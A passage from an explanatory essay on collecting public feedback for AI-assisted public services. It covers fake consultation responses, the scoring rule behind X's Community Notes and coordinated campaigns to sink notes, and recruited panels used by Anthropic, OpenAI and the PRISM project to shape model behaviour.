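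The charity mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) favours making each request useful to more people. mySociety's website WhatDoTheyKnow publishes requests so that others needn't ask the same question, and its FixMyStreet service tries to reduce duplicate reports of a fault. This saves work without making it harder for anyone to submit a request or report. But researchers have used duplicate reports to work out which districts of New York under-report fallen branches, so a service that discourages duplicates should at least record that a second person tried to report the fault.

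Councils can also use AI to answer complaints. *Wiltshire Council turns to AI as complaints surge* (Eichler, 2026) describes a council exploring this after a sharp rise in complaints. Using a model to draft replies would reduce the backlog for everyone, but using one to decide which complaints look serious could favour those that sound as if a lawyer wrote them.

### Removing fake responses

The UK government's 2023 consultation on smoking and youth vaping received 118,756 responses, and officials removed 90,835 of them as automated. The number removed doesn't measure AI use, because a short script can submit a web form thousands of times without a language model.

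Removing the fake responses was clearly right, since otherwise whoever ran the software would have outvoted everybody else by three to one. But the remaining 27,921 responses came from people who had chosen to take part, and deleting the fakes did not make those people more representative. If a prankster had added 760 fakes to the 240 replies about repair visits and the landlord had deleted them all, a tenth of the tenants would still have sent 62.5% of the remaining replies.

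Filtering out fake submissions can make the imbalance worse. Councils say they recognise AI text by its length, bullet points and stock phrases, but a filter based on those signs would also reject submissions from real people who needed help with their writing. The UK's information regulator, the ICO (2026), says it wants everyone to have effective access to information while keeping the service workable. According to Media Drum World, the ICO's position is that an AI-drafted request is still a request. It is fairer to check that a real person sent a submission than to judge it by how it is written.

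### The argument from better reasons

Some people would say much of this inequality is harmless, because a consultation exists to improve a decision and officials should follow the best reasons whoever gives them. On this view, if banks and their lawyers explain more clearly how a rule would go wrong, they deserve more influence than a thousand people who merely dislike banks. This defence doesn't depend on anyone's feelings or losses, unlike the claim that people with more at stake deserve more say.

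The Dodd-Frank study gives this idea some support. Carpenter and colleagues tested several routes by which a company's wealth might lead to success. The technical and legal content of comments accounted for much of the link, while campaign donations and lobbying spending accounted for little. The best-scoring comments also included one from Occupy the SEC, a consumer advocacy group, which proposed that a rule on banks' investments should also cover those of their top employees. The SEC made the change, so a detailed argument can evidently succeed without a rich sponsor.

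This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The researchers measured sophistication by counting financial terms and legal citations, so they can't tell whether an argument was sound. Longer comments contain more jargon and also more phrases that might match the final rule, so length may explain part of the link between the two. The lobbying figures are also incomplete because, as Libgober and Carpenter (2024) point out in *Lawyers as Lobbyists*, exceptions in the disclosure law let many of the most powerful advocates leave out their work by describing it as lawyering. Some of the influence that seems to come from good arguments could therefore come from well-connected lawyers.

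Even if every submitted argument is correct, the collection can be one-sided. Suppose the landlord asks whether scaffolding should go up in winter. The contractors send ten accurate points about cost and labour. Night-shift workers on the third floor won't be able to sleep, but none of them has time to respond, so nobody raises this. An official who judges every submitted argument correctly will still lean towards the contractors, because the workers' objection was never submitted.

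Experts have an advantage only on some questions. A surveyor knows better than a tenant which wall will let in water. But if two homes are equally damp and the budget covers repairs to only one, the surveyor has no special authority on whether a newborn or a pensioner should come first. Submissions often mix technical claims with opinions about priorities, and a surveyor's confidence about the wall can make their opinion about the families seem more authoritative.

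Chatbots weaken the defence further. Legal citations used to be at least a sign that somebody had done some work. Now a resident can produce 20 pages of them in a minute, and some of the cases may not exist. If officials or an AI system treated technical language as a sign of good reasons, they would reward whoever used the better chatbot. To avoid this, they would have to check the reasons themselves, which is slow, and the many long submissions leave less time for it.

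So the argument justifies giving weight to a sound point, but not to who makes it or how often. It also gives governments a reason to look for missing points. Carpenter and colleagues suggest paying for legal and technical help for poorer organisations, and note that the US energy regulator has begun something similar. A landlord could look for missing points cheaply by sending someone to ask the tenants on the third floor.

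## Community Notes and the rule that asks opponents to agree

When officials count how often people raise a theme, a group can gain influence by sending more responses. The Community Notes programme on the social network X uses a rule meant to prevent this. Volunteers write short notes correcting posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

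An algorithm estimates from past ratings which raters usually disagree with each other, then scores the notes. According to X's *About Community Notes on X*, the company's staff cannot edit the notes. Community Notes has one feature of a governing AI, in that feedback from some users determines what all users see. The system has little power, since a note only adds context and the post normally stays up. The ratings also don't change the publication rule, which X's engineers write.

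### From majority rule to agreement between camps

To join Community Notes, people need an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent violations of X's policies, as Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*. New members can only rate notes at first, and they earn the right to write them once five of their ratings have matched the notes' final status.

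The programme began in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. At first it showed a note if at least 84% of raters found it helpful, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). A side that outnumbered its opponents by a little over five to one could therefore publish a note that every opponent rejected. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), most of them at Twitter, designed a replacement called *bridging*, and the company switched to it on 28 February 2022. Meta has since adopted the same principle in the United States, according to its *Helpful Community Notes*.

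### What the scoring model estimates

The model treats "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

- $\mu$ is a general term for how favourable ratings are overall.
- $i_u$ is the rater's term, which is high for people who call most notes helpful.
- $i_n$ is the note's term, which measures how helpful people find the note once the other parts are accounted for.
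- $f_u f_n$ is the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's. It is positive when both are on the same side of a neutral midpoint and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The model learns all these numbers together from the ratings, with no information about anyone's politics. It places two people close together if they have rated the same notes alike. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared the resulting line with independent estimates of political position in 13 countries and found that it matched the main political divide fairly well in all of them.

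The model estimates a note's term, in effect, by subtracting the general, rater and viewpoint parts from each rating and averaging the remainders. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) gives this estimate as the sum of the remainders divided by $n + \lambda$, where $n$ is the number of ratings and $\lambda$ is a small penalty that pulls the terms of notes with few ratings towards zero.

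In the basic model, a note qualifies as helpful if its term is at least 0.40, according to Bertani and colleagues. X has since added other conditions. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists several requirements, including that the note's viewpoint lie no more than 0.5 from the midpoint and that the note have a minimum surplus of helpful ratings. X also runs variants of the model for particular topics and groups.

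### Why extra votes from one side add little

Suppose there are two camps, left and right, with viewpoints of 1 and −1. Let the general term be 0.3 and ignore differences in how generous raters are. If $L$ and $R$ are the average ratings a note gets from each camp, the model has to fit

$$L = 0.3 + i_n + f_n \qquad R = 0.3 + i_n - f_n$$

Adding the two equations removes the viewpoint and leaves

$$i_n = \frac{L+R}{2} - 0.3$$

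The number of ratings from each camp has dropped out, so only the camps' averages matter. Note A corrects a right-wing politician and Note B warns about a fake charity:

| Note | Left raters who found it helpful | Right raters who found it helpful | Share of all raters | Note's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 of 100 | 1 of 10 | 87% | 0.22 |
| A, with ten times the left turnout | 950 of 1,000 | 1 of 10 | 94% | 0.22 |
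| B | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.50 |

Under the new rule, X shows B and withholds A, although A has six times as many supporters. The old majority rule would have done the opposite. Another 900 ratings from the left would not change the result, because the left's average would stay at 95%. Even unanimous support on the left would raise A's term only to 0.25. To reach 0.40, A would also need the approval of 40% of the right.

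If nobody on the right rates A, its note term falls to about 0.11. The ratings can't then show whether the left likes A because it is helpful or because it is left-wing, so the result depends on the penalties. X's code penalises large note terms five times as heavily as large viewpoints, so the model attributes five sixths of the support to viewpoint, and the left can't get A approved just because the right hasn't rated it.

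### How people responded to the rule

Bertani and colleagues compared 4,367 contributors and 8,805 notes from before and after the switch. Under majority rule, contributors had formed two distinct blocs that praised their own side's notes and rejected the other's. After the switch the blocs were less distinct, even among contributors active in both periods. The share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%, but negative ratings followed party lines less closely. X had told contributors about the change in a banner, so some may have adapted to it. Other causes are also possible, because the programme was growing and changing in other ways.

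It is less clear whether the notes improved. Ten independent evaluators scored 160 notes, and the later ones averaged higher (28.8 against 15.5), but a gap that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.155). The paper's discussion nevertheless associates the switch with more helpful notes.

### Numbers can still block a note

Extra ratings matter when they change a camp's average. If 50 more people on the right rate Note B and all call it unhelpful, the right's approval falls from 80% to 13%, and B's term drops from 0.50 to 0.17. A camp with enough raters can therefore stop a note that some of its own members had supported, though it can't push one through by numbers alone.

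Something like this may have happened after an X account called Shadow of Ezra posted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. Columbia Journalism Review reports that a note refuting it gained helpful status in about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers on the messaging service Telegram to rate the note unhelpful, and within about a day the note had lost its status. This doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, but the reporters found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or another urged subscribers to rate notes. These campaigns are deliberate, but capture could also happen unintentionally if members of one camp dislike being corrected and rate notes accordingly.

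### The busiest raters

Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model on 212.9 million ratings from just over a million people. The busiest 1% gave 23.1% of the ratings and the busiest 10% gave 61.5%. The model also estimates the viewpoints of the busiest raters most precisely. It applies the same penalty to everyone's viewpoint, so the estimate for someone who has rated ten notes stays close to the midpoint unless the evidence is strong, while thousands of ratings easily outweigh the penalty.

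Ratings also determine where the midpoint is, so the number of raters on each side can affect a note's score this way too. The example placed the two camps equally far from the midpoint. If the model had put the left at 0.5 and the right at −1, the left's average would count twice as much as the right's, and Note A's term would be 0.37 instead of 0.22. Andreou and Sirivianos warn that a small, unrepresentative core of raters may shape the whole scale, but they don't measure how much this changes which notes appear.

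Nudo and colleagues tested the influence of the busiest raters by rerunning X's published code without them. When they removed just the ten busiest of 1.3 million raters, 4,587 of 152,565 displayed notes (3%) lost their helpful status. Removing the busiest 10,000 changed many more decisions. (The paper gives that group as about 0.007% of raters, but it is nearly 0.8%.) The busiest raters were also more polarised than the rest, and the top tenth leaned more Republican.

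Part of this effect must come from losing so many ratings at once, whoever gave them. Nudo and colleagues don't compare it with the effect of removing the same number of ratings at random, which would show how much depends on who gave them. Either way, the programme depends heavily on a few people. The researchers suggest capping how much any one person's activity counts.

### A disagreement that the model has no place for

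The model gives each person one viewpoint, so it can capture only one kind of disagreement. Suppose a note cites a public health agency that half the left and half the right trust. On each side, those who trust the agency rate the note helpful and the rest rate it unhelpful. Both sides then average 0.5, which gives the note a term of 0.2 and a viewpoint of zero. A note that everyone rated "somewhat helpful" would get the same numbers.

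Andreou and Sirivianos found that real ratings contain a second disagreement of roughly this kind. When they gave each rater and note two viewpoints, the model's error on ratings it had not been trained on fell by 6%, and adding a third viewpoint barely reduced it further. They also estimated people's viewpoints without using any notes about COVID or Ukraine. The second viewpoint still helped predict how those people rated notes on both subjects, so it can't simply reflect which subjects they like to rate.

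They interpret the second viewpoint as trust in institutions because notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it, but they acknowledge that part of the pattern may reflect region, language or how generous people are.

Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of the fifth with the least disagreement on the second viewpoint and 11.7% of the fifth with the most. Adding the second viewpoint to the model wouldn't be enough to get the unpublished notes published, because their terms are low in both versions of the model, and some may just be worse notes. X would also have to decide what counts as agreement. It would publish even fewer notes if it required agreement across both divides, and more if it required agreement across only one.

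### People who never write or rate

The rule can only select from the notes that volunteers propose, and volunteers tend to write for their own side. Across almost two million notes, Andreou and Sirivianos found a correlation of 0.538 between the author's viewpoint and the note's on the political line, and of 0.358 on the second line. About 71% of notes were on the author's side of the political midpoint, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of this correlation may arise because people write and rate notes on the same subjects, and the model estimates their viewpoints from those ratings.

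Suppose left-leaning volunteers propose 800 notes correcting right-wing posts, and right-leaning volunteers propose 200 correcting left-wing posts. If 10% of each pass, readers see 80 corrections of the right and 20 of the left. Each published note has support from both camps, but the 4-to-1 ratio depends on how many notes each side had time to write. That ratio could also be correct if right-wing posts were misleading four times as often, but we can't tell from the ratings whether they were.

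AI can write some of the missing notes. In late 2025, X began admitting AI accounts that write notes, and R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that their notes go through the same human ratings as everyone else's. But more writers don't help where raters are scarce, as in some smaller languages.

Greek is the clearest case. Only 1,921 of the 2.33 million notes that Andreou and Sirivianos studied were in Greek script. The median Greek note received 19 ratings, against 37 for all notes, and X published 7.76% of Greek notes, against 10.85% overall. When the researchers adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.68%, statistically indistinguishable from the overall rate. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from having too few raters rather than from how the rule treats notes that do get rated. The adjustment may overstate the effect of having few raters,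 because a published note attracts further ratings.

The Greek result doesn't hold for every small language. Korean had even fewer notes, yet X published 14.19% of them. Hindi stayed slightly below the overall rate, at 9.29%, even after the adjustment. Andreou and Sirivianos suggest recruiting raters in underserved languages and using machine translation to let more people rate each note. They advise against lowering the threshold, because in a small community a few organised people could then meet it.

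The same problem can exist among speakers of a widely used language, but it is harder to detect there. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that contributors are self-selected and that X publishes no information about who they are. Suppose night-shift workers on the left and the right agree that a note about night buses is wrong, but none of them rates notes. The model can't estimate their viewpoints, and the note can be published if day workers on the left and the right agree that it is helpful. Reweighting can't correct this because the night-shift workers have submitted no ratings, so somebody would have to recruit people who don't volunteer.

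### Accurate notes that readers never see

Most proposed notes never appear. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 11.97% of the notes that called a post misleading had reached helpful status by March 2025. Contributors had jointly rejected another 2.81%, and the remaining 85.22% had no verdict. A missing verdict doesn't always mean that the camps disagreed, since about a sixth of all notes had fewer than five ratings.

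Notes about elections appeared less often than other notes from the same weeks:

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, 39% of notes about scams and impersonation appeared. The gap doesn't prove that X withheld accurate notes about elections, because volunteers may write worse notes when they argue about politics. Notes that cited professional fact-checkers are slightly better evidence that X withheld accurate notes, although a note can misrepresent a good source. Only 21.3% of them appeared in the United States, though that was nearly twice the general rate.

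Researchers who judged the notes themselves reached a similar conclusion. *The trust consensus paradox*, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), found that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished. According to Nudo and colleagues, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Rated Not Helpful* (2024) found that most misleading posts with an accurate proposed note never displayed one. The center is a campaign group and its report covers misleading claims about the US election, so the results may not apply to posts in general.

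An accurate note can fail because one camp dislikes what it shows. The model measures whether opponents find a note helpful, which is only indirectly related to whether it is true. When they disagree, the post stays uncorrected, which benefits its author, including prominent politicians and their supporters on both sides. Among posts with a proposed note, 3% of Elon Musk's and under 0.1% of those from Kamala Harris's campaign account received a publicly visible one.

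### Using the rule to make binding decisions

X can always withhold a note, but a landlord has to send repair teams at some hour. In the earlier example, 62.5% of the replies were for daytime visits because group B replied at a higher rate, although group A, which made up 90% of the tenants, wanted evening visits. Averaging the two groups' results instead gives each option 50%, whichever group replies more.

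This removes B's advantage. Unlike reweighting, the agreement rule doesn't need to know how large the groups are, but it gives two camps about equal power even when one is nine times the size of the other. Someone who thinks every affected person should count equally would see this as a new distortion in B's favour.

Neither timetable would win both groups' agreement, so the landlord would keep the current one. If visits already take place in the daytime, B gets what it wants without persuading anyone. The rule works better for proposals that can wait, such as texting tenants the evening before a visit. Both groups might support that, and if they didn't, nobody would be worse off.

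## Recruited public panels as a source of feedback

People volunteer to rate Community Notes, so the scoring rule can't help groups who never rate. An organiser could instead pick people who resemble the whole population and pay them to answer. In the repair-visits example, the landlord would draw 200 names at random from the tenancy list, about 180 from group A and 20 from group B. If everyone answered, B would supply about 10% of the answers instead of 62.5%.

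Nobody has a list like that for a chatbot. Organisers usually recruit from a company's pool of people willing to do surveys or online tasks, and choose the right numbers of men and women, young and old. Anthropic, OpenAI and a team led from the University of Oxford have each recruited roughly 1,000 or more people to say how language models should behave.

### A constitution written by 1,000 Americans

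*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology. Members of the public supplied the written principles for *constitutional AI*, a training method in which a model uses such principles to compare answers.

A survey company provided 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, but it couldn't match them by race. The researchers also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They cite a survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. If the filter excluded everyone else, that was about two in five adults, and an AI system can affect those people too.

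Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They had to cast 30 votes before writing anything, which cut down on repetition. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training couldn't meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

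To choose among them, software first sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. It then gave each statement $s$ a score for *group-aware consensus*:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

A statement's score is the estimated chance that a random member of one group agrees with it, multiplied by the same estimate for each other group. If 95% of one group and 30% of the other agree, the statement scores 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.29, however large the first group is. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. The lowest score selected was 0.723, which is what a statement gets when about 85% of each of two groups agrees.

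*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That seems right for minorities scattered across the two groups, but wrong for the groups themselves, since either could block what the other wanted. Suppose a tenth of each group has a disability, and they all reject a principle that everybody else accepts. The principle still scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and goes into the constitution. The formula protects only groups that the software identifies from voting patterns.

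Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Every principle then counted equally, although Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some probably mattered more to people than others.

### How the public's model behaved

The team trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. Both models were trained with the same human feedback on helpfulness, so the panel controlled only part of the training.

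About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more stress on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour. On a standard test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories. The models scored about the same on general knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%), and paid raters found no clear difference in helpfulness.

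The raters did rate the models slightly differently on harm, with a gap equivalent to one model winning 53% of comparisons. It is hard to tell which model did better, because the results table labels the score "harmfulness", the text calls it "harmlessness", and the discussion treats it as a sign that Anthropic's version was more helpful.

The public model also matched Americans' political opinions less well than the other model did, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public model declining more often to give an opinion. The panel had asked for impartiality, and the model apparently became somewhat more impartial as a result. People can therefore want an AI to say something different from what they would say themselves, so a model that matches a group's opinions isn't necessarily doing what that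 group wants.

It is less certain that the public's values caused the other differences. The two constitutions differed in wording as well as content, and the team trained only one model on each. A third model, trained on Anthropic's principles rewritten in the public's positive style, would have helped to separate the effects of wording and content. *C3AI* (2025) points out that researchers had yet to investigate how far models trained this way follow particular principles. The raters who compared the finished models came from a different company's pool than the panel, so the experiment can't show whether the panel would have preferred the model trained on the constitution it had helped to write.

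### What OpenAI asked, and what it changed

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English. The company wanted to compare their views with its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave.

Each participant saw five to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices, all without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers by applying the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

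The 80% agreement is weaker support for the rules than it looks. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement could therefore come from what the model had already learned about people's preferences.

Where people and the model disagreed, a researcher and an automated system each proposed changes to the rules. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated system missed this. An internal review then considered the proposals alongside safety policy, practicality and product changes already under way.

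According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a firm that sells AI services, one adopted change clarified the rule on political persuasion. The old wording allowed "general" persuasive content, while the new wording allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic or politician, and keeps the ban on manipulating people based on their particular characteristics. Many participants also wanted the chatbot to tailor political content to particular audiences, but its developer rejected this because of the risk of mass targeting. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which the developer postponed.

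The panel changed some wording, and OpenAI did not adopt the two larger requests in that summary at the time. There was a case for refusing the first, because someone judging a single tailored message has no reason to think about the effects of millions of them, and OpenAI says the study wasn't designed to bring out such effects. But the company made that judgment alone, and it didn't check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

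OpenAI also says that public input is less likely to change rules with higher authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has five levels, from root rules that no user or outside developer can override to guidelines that context can override. A panel therefore has the most influence over defaults that a user could change anyway. In a governing AI, the most important rules would be the ones nobody can opt out of, so this arrangement would give the public the least influence over the rules in which it most needs a say. The *Model Spec* also says that OpenAI's models don't yet fully follow it, so changing a rule may not immediately change their behaviour.

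A panel like this could still have shown whether people who said nothing during the GPT-4o protest wanted a warmer chatbot, which the protest left open.

### How much disagreement survives the summary

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the criteria that OpenAI's participants rated or wrote for judging answers. The full version has around 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, and many of the criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context.

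The condensed version keeps at most four compatible criteria per request. For the Senegal question, it omits both criteria about religion. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

The full version gives unusual views more weight. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 out of 10 therefore scores 5 × 2 = 10, the same as one rated 10 by its author alone. Participants never saw one another's written criteria, so a lone author could get that score without persuading anyone. Neither method is neutral, and the choice between them affects whose views count even when the panel stays the same.

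### Changing who is on the panel

*The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset collected by an Oxford-led team, which recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries from an online work platform. The British and American participants included samples matched to each country's census. Participants filled in a survey and then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They usually began by scoring answers from four models, then continued with the one they liked best. The researchers asked them to divide their conversations between ordinary tasks, questions about values and controversial subjects.

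Identity partly predicted what people talked about, though people from very different backgrounds often raised similar subjects. Model rankings also varied with the individual, the type of conversation and the group whose ratings the researchers counted. A company asking which model was best could therefore get a different answer depending on which group it asked.

In their third analysis, Kirk and colleagues let a narrow group of people choose their favourite model, then calculated how well it would suit everyone else. Larger and more representative groups chose models that served the population better, and minorities benefited most.

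Size and representativeness do different jobs. Suppose 55% of a population prefers model X to model Y, but only 45% of one group does. The table shows how often a majority vote would pick Y, the model that most people like less:

| Jury size | Random jury from everyone | Random jury from the one group |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 37% | 63% |
| 101 | 16% | 84% |
| 1,001 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Enlarging a representative jury removes bad luck, whereas enlarging an unrepresentative one only makes the mistake more certain.

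The jury analysis let groups choose between existing models and didn't train any new ones. It complements the experiments that fine-tuned copies of a model on different groups' ratings, because it measures whether people outside a group would be content with the model the group chose. But Kirk and colleagues don't claim that even their census-matched samples are fully representative, since the samples are small and come from people who do online work.

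### People who decline the invitation

People can decline an invitation to join a panel, so who accepts can be biased in the same way as who volunteers. In the harder version of the repair-visits example, half of group A would be happy with daytime visits and so had little reason to reply. Of all tenants, 55% supported daytime visits, but support was only 19% in the reweighted replies.

Suppose the landlord invites tenants at random to join a panel and pays them. Among A's tenants, 25% of the contented half accept and 35% of the rest do. About 42% of A's panel members then favour daytime visits, compared with 50% of all A's tenants. If B's tenants make up a tenth of the panel, which is their correct share, the estimate for all tenants is 47.5%.

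The error has fallen from 36 points to 7.5, but even a good panel can mislead when opinion is closely divided. This one puts support at 47.5% when a majority is in favour, so a landlord who relies on it to choose the more popular timetable will pick the wrong one.

Matching a panel to the public on more traits helps only if those traits are related to whatever keeps people away. Recruiting harder can also help, as it seems to have done for the American vaccination poll that recruited by post and lent out tablets. An organiser should also record who refused, then pursue a small random sample of them until they answer. If their views differ from the panel's, the organiser has found a bias and can roughly estimate its size.

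### Who writes the questions

Organisers can influence a panel's feedback even if they don't choose its members. OpenAI selected the requests in advance and acknowledges that those requests shaped the feedback. Anthropic's participants could write their own statements, but the researchers wrote the first 21, decided which of the participants' statements were irrelevant, and set the number of ideas to match the company's own document.

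The form of the question also matters. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what the 1,500 PRISM participants wrote when asked to describe in their own words how an AI should behave. Truthfulness (49%) was the only value that more than a quarter of them mentioned, and they meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, others wanted expert opinion, and others wanted to hear unpopular views. Participants also disagreed about how human a chatbot should seem and how strict its safety limits should be.

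In the Anthropic experiment, by contrast, the typical statement won broad agreement, and Huang and colleagues suggest that public input might transcend partisan divides. The two findings are compatible because it is easy to agree with someone else's proposal that an AI should be unbiased. The consensus could disappear once the panel has to decide which of two answers about abortion is unbiased.

The PRISM answers averaged 40 words, so people may have left out values they would have endorsed if asked. Two human coders agreed only moderately about which values an answer expressed, so the percentages are approximate.

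Publishing the data, as both companies' researchers did, makes it harder to steer a panel unnoticed, because outsiders can try another threshold or another way of counting. But publication doesn't oblige anyone to act on the answers. To create that obligation, the organiser would have to announce beforehand what result would change the rule, and give reasons for any refusal. Bachmann and colleagues argue that the public should also decide how much weight each group gets, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that developers can't override it with technical arguments. Somebody still has to convene the council, but an organiser who lets the public set its agenda has less room to avoid awkward subjects.

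### Faults that a panel misses

Suppose a software error cancels the repair bookings of 20 households out of 20,000. A random panel of 100 households has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and a panel of 1,000 has a 64% chance. The panel also has to meet at the right time, and somebody has to ask a question that brings the problem up. If each affected household has a one in ten chance of ringing to complain, the landlord has an 88% chance of hearing about the problem that way.

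Recruited panels are better at comparing districts than at flagging urgent faults, while the opposite is true of complaint lines. A larger panel can flag more of these faults, but it is expensive.

Organisers can at least ask a panel more than once. Hitzig and colleagues brought back 685 of OpenAI's original participants and added 297 new people from 31 countries to rank fresh answers. The criteria from the first round predicted individual choices a little over 60% of the time in both groups, compared with 50% for guessing. They therefore had some predictive value, though not much, for people who had no part in writing them. But each round loses some members, and those who stay get to know the system better than the public does.

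### One panel for the whole world

It is unclear who should be on a panel for a general-purpose model, because the model has users in most countries and also affects people who never use it. A landlord setting up a tenant panel, by contrast, knows who its tenants are.

A random sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of about three points for a town or a continent, but hearing each public separately requires an adequate sample from each. PRISM has an average of 20 people per country, which would give a margin of about 22 points for a single country even if they were a random sample. All its participants speak English, and Anthropic's panel was entirely American. Neither can show what people in rural Indonesia want, for example, and including those people in a global average would give them little influence on the result.

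OpenAI raises the possibility of several sets of defaults for people with different values. That could work for a chatbot's tone, but it works less well for a rule about whom a public service helps first, because everyone competing for the same budget needs the same rule.

This objection is weaker for a governing AI than for a chatbot, since public bodies usually serve a defined population and can recruit from it. But a landlord will probably buy a general-purpose model and build its system on it. A tenants' panel could then decide how the system ranks repairs, but not what the underlying model learned before the landlord bought it. If that model gives curt replies to people who write poor English, the tenants can ask the landlord to correct for this or buy a different model.

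### Letting complaints find problems and panels rank them

Complaints and panels fail in different ways, so a public body could use each for what it does better. The landlord would use complaints to find out what is going wrong. A panel would then decide how much each kind of problem matters, without ruling on individual homes. Neither method would show how many households have a problem but never report it, so the landlord would also visit some homes at random.

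In the invented figures below, the visits supply the share of affected households that complain, and the panel scores how serious each problem is from 0 to 10:

| Problem | Complaints | Share who complain | Households affected | Panel's score | Priority (households × score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late repair visits | 120 | 40% | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Damp bedrooms | 45 | 15% | 300 | 6 | 1,800 |
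| Unlit stairwells | 30 | 5% | 600 | 2 | 1,200 |

Complaints alone would put late visits first and stairwells last. If the landlord multiplied the complaints by the panel's scores and skipped the home visits, damp would move to the top but stairwells would stay last. Adding the home visits moves stairwells above late visits.

If panel members could only rank reported problems, their rankings would share the bias in the complaints, so they should be able to add problems, as Anthropic's participants could add statements. They may also underrate a hardship that few of them have experienced. A random panel of 100 could easily contain nobody who depends on a stairlift, so members should hear from people who do before they score that problem. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy organisations could speak for the wider public when decisions need specialist knowledge, and such organisations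 could also speak to the panel about hardships its members have not experienced.

None of the three studies (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and PRISM) tested this division of labour. OpenAI has most of what it would need, since it collects feedback both through forms and from recruited participants. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms in which the company is investing. But OpenAI's 2025 exercise used requests that the company had chosen rather than problems that users had reported, and it didn't compare the results with what complaints alone would have changed.

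A landlord with enough estates could run the comparison by randomly assigning each estate to a system that it adjusts using complaints alone, a panel alone, or both. After a year, inspectors who didn't know which estate had which system would count the remaining serious faults. The landlord would also ask a fresh random sample of tenants, including people who had never complained or sat on a panel, whether the right repairs had come first.
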